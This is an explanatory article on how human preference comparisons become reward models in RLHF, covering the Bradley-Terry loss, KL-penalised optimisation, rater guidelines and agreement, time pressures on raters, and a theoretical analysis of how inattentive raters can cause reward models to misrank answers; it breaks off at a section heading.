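# Preference Comparisons as a Proxy for Helpfulness in Training Language Models

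## How rater choices become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their answers. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

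In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, with people comparing video clips a second or two long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were both using it to build general-purpose assistants. It is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the crowd workers the company engages.

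Preference comparisons are meant to train an assistant that helps its users, but they record only which of two answers a person picked. That choice is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for helpfulness, and its usefulness depends on how often people pick the answers that help them.

### One prompt, two answers, one choice

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person choosing between the replies, called the rater, picked GPT-4's. Raters can be paid contractors, study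 participants or users.

Training sets hold tens of thousands of these comparisons or more. Each one enters training as just the prompt, the two answers and the winner. The data is the same whether this rater knew that Zuma had left office, liked a full sentence better than a bare name, or found the advice about checking sources reassuring.

The rater may not pick the answer that helps the user more, and the reward model may not correctly predict which answer the rater will pick. In the South African president example, the more helpful answer, the rater's pick and the predicted pick are presumably the same.

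Raters can pick the less helpful answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's early account of the method, Bai, Jones and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful but found that they still often preferred answers with broken web links. The reward model can also mispredict which answer a rater will choose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that reward models correctly predicted about 72% of choices by raters whose choices were in the training data, and about 70% of choices by other raters. Some of these errors are unavoidable because raters disagree with one another.

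A reward model's prediction can stray far from a considered judgement, as it did on a test pair that Anthropic researchers wrote by hand. A user asks for help understanding the US presidential election. One answer apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other gives a fluent account of the Electoral College with the numbers wrong (it puts the total at 270 electors, which is roughly the majority a candidate needs). The researchers had marked the apology as better, but Bai and colleagues report that their reward models strongly favoured the fluent account. They reasonably caution that the reward models had trained only on text written by language models, so a human-written answer may have been unlike their training data. It is also doubtful that the apology helped anybody, though it did no damage.

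In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A developer who improves that accuracy can better predict raters' choices but hasn't yet learned anything about users.

### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. That number is the score of an answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into the probability of a choice:

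> P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds, and the probability that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer approaches 1 as the gap between the scores widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Bai and colleagues report that one point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

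Training runs the formula backwards. The scores are unknown and the choices are known, so the developers look for scores under which the observed choices were as probable as possible. They do it by minimising a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

> loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 0.731. If the rater does choose A, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.269, or 1.313.

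| Score difference | Probability that the rater picks the higher-scored answer | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |

Each comparison changes the scores in proportion to how improbable the rater's choice was under the model. If A scores 1 point above B, a choice of A widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.269, and a choice of B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.731. These changes cancel out if raters pick A in 73.1% of such cases, so the gap settles at the value that matches how often raters make the choice. Bai and colleagues checked this on comparisons held out of training, and the reward model trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula closely. Real raters depart from the formula in some ways. Christiano and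 colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

Raters can compare more than two answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt and then broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers supplied 36 comparisons.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The zero point is therefore a convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their contractors had written scored 0 on average. A high score means that an answer would probably beat the alternatives, but all of them, including that answer, could be bad. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't show whether a good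 answer to one prompt ranks above a good answer to another.

The size of a gap reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, which may not be what a user cares about. If almost all raters notice that one answer has tidier formatting, the gap is wide, and a ruinous mistake in the other answer barely changes it if few raters notice the mistake.

Finally, the reward model gives each answer a single score, whatever the reasons behind the raters' choices. Lambert lists what goes into that score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface on the screen. Over many thousands of comparisons, a reward model can learn roughly how much each of these counts, since some correct answers are curt and some wrong ones are long. But the score still adds them all together, so polish can make up for inaccuracy,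 to a degree set by the raters' choices.

### Training against the scores

The next step changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and the model before this step is the base policy. It has usually had some schooling already: after learning to predict text in bulk, it has learned to imitate example answers. The aim now is to find a policy that maximises

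> average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the base policy seldom gives.

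The number β is the optimisation strength. When it is large, the penalty is light and the policy can travel a long way for a small gain in reward. (Notation differs between papers. Ziegler and colleagues and most of their successors write β for the weight of the penalty, which makes their β the reciprocal of the one used here, and Liu and colleagues call that weight τ.)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out an exact solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by exp(β × reward), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often, and one scores a point higher. At β = 1 the new policy gives the better-scored answer 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who would choose it. At β = 5 it gives that answer over 99% of the time, even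 though about a quarter of raters would have chosen the other one. Rare answers can become common in the same way. If the base policy gives an answer once in a thousand times, and that answer scores three points above all the others, the new policy gives it about 2% of the time at β = 1 and 89% of the time at β = 3.

The main reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on answers like those the base policy writes, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give this reason in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer.

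Nobody can list all possible answers, so developers approximate the solution by trial and error, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes well-scored answers a little more probable, with a limit on how much any one update can change. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels. Because raters aren't needed here, a limited number of their choices can be used to grade an unlimited number of new answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, collects no new human labels at any stage. It uses an already published reward model and takes its prompts from Anthropic's public dataset. Large developers tend instead to repeat the cycle of collecting preferences and training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production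 RLHF as a continuing process in which developers regularly update both the preference data and the reward models.

A cruder method, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Bai and colleagues, who call it rejection sampling, mostly used N = 16 when they gathered comparisons this way. The best of sixteen answers scores higher, on average, than about 94% of what the base policy would write for that prompt. Raising N is another way to optimise harder, though the result is always something the base policy could have written unaided. The extra computation comes at the moment of use, when the system writes sixteen answers to deliver one. Because best-of-N needs no training run, it is also handy for experiments. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older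 automatic measure of summary quality.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO rearranges the exact solution for the best policy to express the reward in terms of that policy. The ratio between the trained policy's probability for an answer and the base policy's probability can then serve as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on this loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

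### Why developers ask for comparisons

Developers could ask people for other kinds of feedback, such as an ideal answer to imitate or a score out of ten. The most common argument for comparisons, made by both Liu and colleagues and Lambert, is that judging is easier than writing. The clearest example is from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip, even though hardly anyone could steer the robot's joints through one.

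The saving is less certain for text. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of rater time on their comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries from their small model, trained on that feedback, to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated summaries. But the larger model had imitated summaries that Reddit users wrote quickly for their own posts. The researchers acknowledge that they could not afford an equal quantity of carefully written summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether those or the comparisons would have produced a better model for the same money. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) offers some indirect support for comparisons. Models that learned from ranked preferences were much better at telling good answers from worse ones than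 models that learned by imitation when quality came in degrees, as with summaries. When answers could only pass or fail, as with code that must run, the two did about equally well.

Comparisons also avoid the difficulty people have with rating scales. Ziegler and colleagues mention in a footnote that their early raters struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. A footnote is weak evidence for such a common practice, but a newer study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), points the same way. The correlation between each person's ranking and the group's ran from 0.78 to 0.92 when people compared pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. People agreed less when giving ratings because they used the scale differently. One person's average was 2.30 and another's 3.65, and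 the share of ratings at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The gain in agreement is modest, though, and it may not hold for subjects such as tax advice, nor does agreement show that the raters are right.

Comparisons lose the strength of a rater's preference. A rater who finds one answer slightly better and a rater who finds it vastly better produce the same data. Bai and colleagues let raters say how strongly they preferred an answer, but then dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

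The last reason is that comparisons work where automatic checks don't. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it can't settle which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, to take Lambert's example. Where automatic checks exist, developers increasingly train on those instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes preference tuning as good at shaping taste and poor at shaping correctness, and reports that work on reasoning and agents often skips it. This division is sensible, but it means that developers rely on comparisons most for the prompts where it is hardest to find out whether the raters chose well.

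### What "helpful" meant in the early papers

The papers that established RLHF as a method for training assistants stated their goals. Askell and colleagues wanted models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They briefly describe a helpful model as one that clearly attempts the task or question, as concisely and efficiently as it can, and asks for details it lacks. Ideally, it also redirects misguided requests, such as by suggesting a different approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language.

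The labelling instructions of Ouyang and colleagues define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task. Examples include using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That test depends on what the rater would like to receive rather than on what happens to the user's task. Raters also put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

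Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly left "helpful" undefined and let raters interpret it as they saw fit, hoping that many people's intuitions would do as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Their raters at least wrote their own prompts and continued the conversation from the answer they chose. OpenAI's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that raters could misunderstand what the user intended.

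Even so, Ouyang and colleagues used rater preference as their main measure of success. Raters preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size without the extra training, 85% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose choices trained it, because a good result shows that the training fitted those people but not whether their judgements capture what matters. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group, who had supplied no training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This largely addresses the concern that the model had merely learned the quirks of about forty contractors. It does not establish whether the model was more helpful, because the second group were also choosing between answers to other people's prompts.

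## How comparisons are collected and how long raters take

How informative a rater's choice is depends partly on how the rater made it. Some raters have made a choice every few seconds by pressing an arrow key, while others have spent most of ten minutes on a single pair.

### Seconds for a video clip

Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds, on average, to compare two video clips that were each one to two seconds long. We can't infer from this how long people need to compare two long written answers.

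Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to pick a clip, the up key to record a tie and the down key for "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs marked "can't tell". 5,000 judgements took about five hours, which would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

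The instructions were simple enough to make such speed reasonable. For one simulated robot, contractors compared how far its centre moved to the right and used its height to break ties. For the Atari games, they first played the game themselves for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. They then picked the clip in which "better things happen", judging only by what they saw. For example, shooting an enemy ship was good, while getting shot was very bad.

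In these tasks, the clip showed much of what mattered. Raters don't see whether a written answer such as a cover letter or a recipe works, because that depends on what happens later, when someone uses it.

### The move to text

The first attempts with text went less smoothly. Ziegler and colleagues sent the labelling company Scale AI instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but they agreed with the company's raters only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. The raters may have been choosing among more than two texts, so these figures can't be compared with the two-way rates below. Looking back on that project, Stiennon and colleagues blamed a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and what the raters judged.

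Their remedy was to supervise raters closely. They hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and tracked agreement throughout the project. Of the raters who filled in a voluntary survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and most had a degree.

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no rule for trading one quality against another, and raters were supposed to learn how to do this through practice. One hard case, which the researchers selected because raters disagreed about it, came from a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Summary A was roughly on topic, but it mentioned doubts about trying on dresses, which she had never expressed,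 as well as doubts about her bridal party. Summary B described her turning into "a blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out nearly everything else. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and their project took thousands of hours of rater time. Two thousand hours would be a little under two minutes per comparison. This is a rough estimate, since the hours may include other rating work, but it is much longer than 3 to 5 seconds. Summaries are also among the easier texts to check, because raters can compare them with the original post.

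The raters for InstructGPT had a much wider range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who had done well on a screening test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups and how well they spotted harmful outputs. The contractors could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Besides ranking the answers, they scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts.

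Ouyang and colleagues don't report how long a ranking took. A time per ranking would be hard to convert into a time per comparison, because the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine answers aren't 36 separate judgements, and one misreading of the prompt can affect all of them.

Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance, and later dataset builders have been unimpressed with its 2022 helpfulness data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, cite tests on difficult pairs of answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data got no more than 60% right, while one trained on HelpSteer2 got over 80%. The researchers work at NVIDIA, which made HelpSteer2, so they aren't neutral. But models trained on NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset scored as badly in the same tests as those trained on Anthropic's.

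### Graded choices with written reasons

NVIDIA has published its rating guidelines along with its data, so its work gives a good view of recent practice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers, each judged by three to five people. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked through two companies, Scale AI and Translated. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, and experience as software engineers to judge code.

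The rater chooses among seven options. Six rate one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The seventh is "neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless. There is no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, who used the same scale a year earlier, wanted to keep raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. Under the 2025 guidelines, raters who still find two answers equal should mark the shorter one as slightly better.

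Raters first score each answer on five scales, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, and justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They then explain their choice between the answers in 10 to 50 words. They may search the internet to check facts, but may not use a chatbot.

Under the guidelines, raters should put helpfulness first and correctness second, and give more weight to the effect of a mistake than to the number of mistakes. Suppose the prompt asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The rater should prefer an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong to one that names England but gets those details right, because the user wanted to know the winner.

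These guidelines contain rules about the length of explanations but no time limit. An average pair comes with about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each. That is about 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Checking and writing add to that, so a rater who followed all the instructions would probably need ten minutes or more.

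The written reasons also give some evidence of what raters paid attention to. About half include words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about half include words about clarity and relevance. Nearly a third mention length or detail. Only 16.5% use words such as "helpful" or "useful", but this count is crude because raters can describe a helpful answer without using those words.

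The company that manages the raters may also affect their verdicts. Verdicts from Scale AI's raters cluster around "better", while those from Translated's raters cluster around no overall preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, but the two groups also rated different prompts, so the cause is uncertain.

### How far raters agree

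When raters choose between two texts, they agree about 60% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who supplied their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and that the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

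Strict selection doesn't seem to raise these figures much. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, paid native English speakers with degrees $16 an hour. Fifty people took a qualifying test on pairs with an obvious winner, and sixteen were hired. Their agreement averaged only 67%, ranging from about 60% to 74% across eleven kinds of task.

The same agreement rate can arise in very different situations. If each rater independently picks the more popular answer 84% of the time on every pair, two raters will agree about 73% of the time. They will also agree about 73% of the time if 46% of the pairs are so clear that everyone agrees and raters choose at random on the rest. Asking more raters would settle almost every pair in the first case but fewer than half in the second. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether a rater would make the same choice again.

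Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets, mainly because their creators removed the disagreements. NVIDIA's researchers measure agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more than one between neighbouring options. The raw judgements in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489, which counts as moderate agreement.

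The researchers then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. If four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive numbers the second, the three closest judgements would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the researchers would drop the pair. This step raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs with no overall preference, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878. The 0.890 that Wang, Zeng and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference was also measured after filtering, so neither figure gives much indication of how readily two raters would agree on a new pair.

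Cleaning the data by removing dissenting judgements makes sense if the dissenting rater wasn't paying attention, but it is harder to defend if that rater noticed an error the others missed. It also makes the preference look more unanimous than it was, which widens the gaps between the scores that a reward model learns.

### Minutes for a piece of code

Code is one of the few areas where researchers have both timed raters and checked their choices against something other than opinion. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked 18 software developers to compare pairs of programs. In some pairs only one program was correct, in others one ran faster, and in others one had a security flaw. The researchers determined the right choice by running tests, counting processor instructions or using software that detects vulnerabilities.

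Three developers judged each pair, and each took 7.8 minutes on average. About one judgement in a hundred took longer than 26 minutes. Even at California's minimum wage, the three judgements would cost $6.10 per pair, compared with less than a cent for one of the video comparisons in 2017.

The researchers took the majority verdict and gave half a point for a tie. The last two columns below are calculated from their published scores.

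| What the developers judged | Average time per developer | Score of the majority verdict | Pairs judged equal | Right when they picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 6.8 minutes | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | about 9 minutes | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | about 9 minutes | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The low score for security is mostly due to ties. In about three quarters of the pairs, the developers saw no difference, even though one program had a flaw that the software could detect. When they chose one program over the other, they were usually right. No developer reported low confidence on any of the three kinds of task.

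These results show that experienced people with plenty of time can miss a difference that matters to the user. Training a reward model on such choices would do little to make it score secure code higher. The results don't show how much the extra minutes helped, because the researchers didn't vary the time allowed. The tasks that took longer had lower scores, probably because they were harder.

The three developers also compared programs by general preference, picking the one they would use themselves. The researchers started with 309 programming tasks and ended up with 145 pairs on which the developers' choices didn't conflict.

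### How an arena vote works

Public arenas are among the quicker methods. Visitors compare anonymous models, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran an arena online and at a machine learning conference in San Francisco to compare models that AI agents had trained.

A visitor writes a question or draws one from a bank, and two models answer side by side. The visitor then votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad", and only afterwards sees the models' names. Visitors who write their own questions have an advantage over most contractors, since they know what they meant to ask. But each conversation gets only one vote, so agreement between raters on the same two answers can't be measured.

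The organisers counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers. If most of the votes from one browser failed this check, they discarded all of that browser's votes. They also filtered out other noisy votes and excluded their own votes. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained, a loss of 23%. Huang and colleagues don't break this loss down by filter, so we can't tell how many votes were discarded for being cast too quickly. They also don't give the minimum reading time or the average time that visitors took. In a second round, 1,319 of 1,444 votes remained, a loss of 9%.

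The organisers also mixed in some pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks in the first round. This is weak evidence that people read the ordinary answers closely, because a glance is enough to notice that an answer is off-topic. The reading-time check is also limited, since it can catch votes cast too quickly but can't show whether slower voters spent the time reading.

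Of the votes kept after the first round, 129 were for "both are bad". The rating formula treats these as ties, with half a win for each model. HelpSteer3-Preference drops a pair if even one rater marks both answers as invalid. In both cases the rater has judged the answers' absolute quality, but that judgment is missing from the final comparison data.

### Time limits on contract raters

Visitors to an arena can take as long as they like, but contract raters may not be able to. OSnews, quoting a Bloomberg investigation from when Google's chatbot was called Bard, reports that contract workers sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Their instructions were convoluted, and the subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws.

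A deadline gives only the maximum time for a judgement, not the average. The accounts also describe raters grading single answers, which may be quicker than comparing two. Still, three minutes is too short even to read an average pair in HelpSteer3-Preference with its conversation.

Google seems to have expected quick judgements from raters. Its guidelines, as reported in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, said raters could sometimes judge an answer from what they already knew or a quick web search, and did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One training example involved Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater who doesn't know the right dose and has no time to look it up can only judge whether the answer sounds right.

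An older rule told raters working on Gemini, Bard's successor, to skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise in areas such as coding or maths, according to Android Authority, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch.

The number of people working under such rules is uncertain. In The Nation (2025), someone who works with raters at the contractor GlobalLogic estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. This outsider's estimate covers many kinds of work besides comparisons.

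### Choosing before anyone acts on the answer

Raters usually choose before anyone has acted on the answer, whether they take seconds or minutes. A contractor who compares two cover letters, for example, doesn't find out which one gets an interview. Some raters can test answers to a limited extent before choosing, as when a developer runs a program or an arena visitor asks a follow-up question.

To measure harm, Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Helpfulness depends on later use in much the same way, yet it remained the main thing raters judged during training.

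HelpSteer3-Preference requires its raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This is a sensible precaution, but the dataset therefore has no comparisons for many of the questions where bad advice would harm the user most.

More time and better instructions can help with what a rater can check, such as a date or a line of code. They help much less when the evidence doesn't exist yet. For example, a rater could spend an hour comparing two revision timetables and still not know which one a student would follow.

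## What a quick choice can reveal in theory

Raters can't penalize a mistake they don't notice. In a study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, even experienced developers comparing code overlooked most of the security flaws. Raters can therefore split evenly between two answers when one is much better, and the Bradley–Terry model would then rate the two as about equally good.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analyzes how this ambiguity affects a reward model. The paper is mostly mathematics, with two tests on existing data. Its most surprising result is that raters can favor the better answer more often than not in every pair and still produce a reward model that ranks the answers wrongly.

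### Attention as a multiplier

Xing's model describes each choice by its log odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing one answer divided by the probability of choosing the other. Log odds of 0 mean an even split, and log odds of 1 mean that 73% of raters choose the first answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds are simply the difference between the two scores. Xing replaces this with:

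> log odds of choosing answer 1 = default + a × (true quality of answer 1 − true quality of answer 2)

Here, "true quality" means how a rater would judge an answer after considering everything relevant, by the standard the developer intended. This is still a judgement, so it may not match how much the answer helps a user.

The attention multiplier, a, determines how strongly a real difference in quality affects the choice. (Xing writes β for it, but β already stands for optimisation strength here.) At a = 0, quality has no effect. The default covers anything that favours one answer regardless of quality, such as the order of the answers on the screen or a familiar format.

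The equation is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of the information it requires. In that theory, a is one divided by the cost of information, so it is high when one answer in a pair is gibberish and low when one cites a study that doesn't exist. Xing says the theory motivates the equation but doesn't strictly imply it, so the equation is best read as a plausible assumption about raters.

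Suppose there is no default. If the true difference is 0.1 and a is 1, the log odds are 0.1 and 52.5% of raters choose the better answer. If the true difference is 10 and a is 0.01, the log odds and the split are the same. A Bradley–Terry fit gives both pairs a score gap of 0.1, although one pair is a near-tie and the other contains an answer that raters should avoid.

If raters' attention is equally low for every pair, all the score gaps shrink by the same factor and the order of the answers stays the same. A default that raters fall back on can also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, for example if they always favour bulleted answers by the same amount, but the reward model then rewards bullets as if they were quality. The more surprising errors arise when attention varies from pair to pair.

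### Three answers in the wrong order

Xing's main example has three answers to one prompt, with true qualities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. It has no defaults. The log odds in the original example are an unspecified small number, and the figures below use 0.2.

| Pair | True difference | a | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
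| A over C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| B over C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 |

Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap and there are three possible answers. Answer A is a correct explanation in continuous prose, B is a numbered list that leaves out a minor step, and C is the same list with its steps in an order that would cause damage. Raters can compare the two lists step by step and see what is wrong with C. Comparing a list with the prose takes more work, and many raters don't do it.

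Most raters choose the better answer in every pair, but if they compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. A's win rates add up to 0.550 + 0.550 = 1.100, B's to 0.450 + 0.731 = 1.181, and C's to 0.719. B loses narrowly to A but has the highest total because it beats C by a wide margin.

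Solving for the scores gives 0.63 for B, 0.52 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that A beats B 47% of the time, but A actually wins 55%. They are also off by about 8 percentage points on each of the other two pairs. No set of scores can fit all three pairs exactly, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The raters' log odds for A over B and B over C add up to 1.2, but their log odds for A over C are only 0.2.

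Ordering candidates by total wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces its link with this kind of fit to the mathematician Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry. The rule matters when raters' attention varies, and also when raters differ in ways that the data doesn't record, such as who they are or what they want. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count in this second case too.

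The result also depends on which pairs the developer chooses to show. If raters compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fit would rank A first, even though the answers and the raters' habits had not changed.

The example simplifies what happens in practice. Many datasets contain only two answers to each prompt, so nobody compares all three pairs of A, B and C. A reversal would then have to arise through features shared by answers to different prompts. That seems possible, since a reward model learns from such features, but Xing leaves reward models that generalise across prompts for future work.

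### Why more choices do not settle it

If the developer collects a million more choices on the same three pairs, the shares will settle closer to 0.550, 0.550 and 0.731, and the fit will still rank B first. More data reduces random error, but this error comes from fitting a single score per answer to choices that don't follow such scores.

A developer could drop the scores and look at the majorities. A beats both of the others, so A is the best answer. This works in Xing's example, but only because the example has no defaults. A developer who doesn't know that can explain the same choices in other ways:

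| True quality of A, B, C | a for A–B, A–C, B–C | Default for A–B, A–C, B–C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 2.0, 0.18, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 |

Every row produces the same choice probabilities, even though A may be far better than B or only barely better. B may even be the best answer, and raters may choose A because of a default unrelated to quality.

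Xing proves that for any quality values and any multipliers, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choices exactly. Statisticians call this non-identification. A larger reward model won't solve it, because the choices don't contain the information needed to decide between the explanations.

Developers can rule out some explanations for a choice by how they collect the data. Showing the answers in random order largely cancels a bias towards whichever comes first, but not a bias towards a format, because an answer keeps its format wherever it appears on the screen.

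Low attention also increases the number of choices needed, even when there are no defaults and the developer knows a. Suppose the true difference between two answers is 1 and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of naming the wrong one as better. By Xing's formula, this takes at least 4 choices if a = 1, at least 325 if a = 0.1, and about 32,400 if a = 0.01, while no number is enough if a = 0.

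The number of choices needed grows as 1/a² because random error in an observed share falls only with the square root of the number of choices. If a is a tenth as large, the lean away from an even split is also about a tenth as large, and detecting it takes a hundred times as many choices.

A handful of judgements per pair, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, is far fewer than needed when attention is low. A reward model also learns from similar pairs elsewhere in the data, but the same trade-off between *a* and the number of judgements applies to the pooled evidence. Slower judging is therefore worth paying for if it makes *a* ten times larger and takes less than a hundred times as long. This supports Xing's practical advice to help raters notice what matters and to be suspicious of even splits on pairs where safety is at stake.

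### Votes that no set of scores can fit

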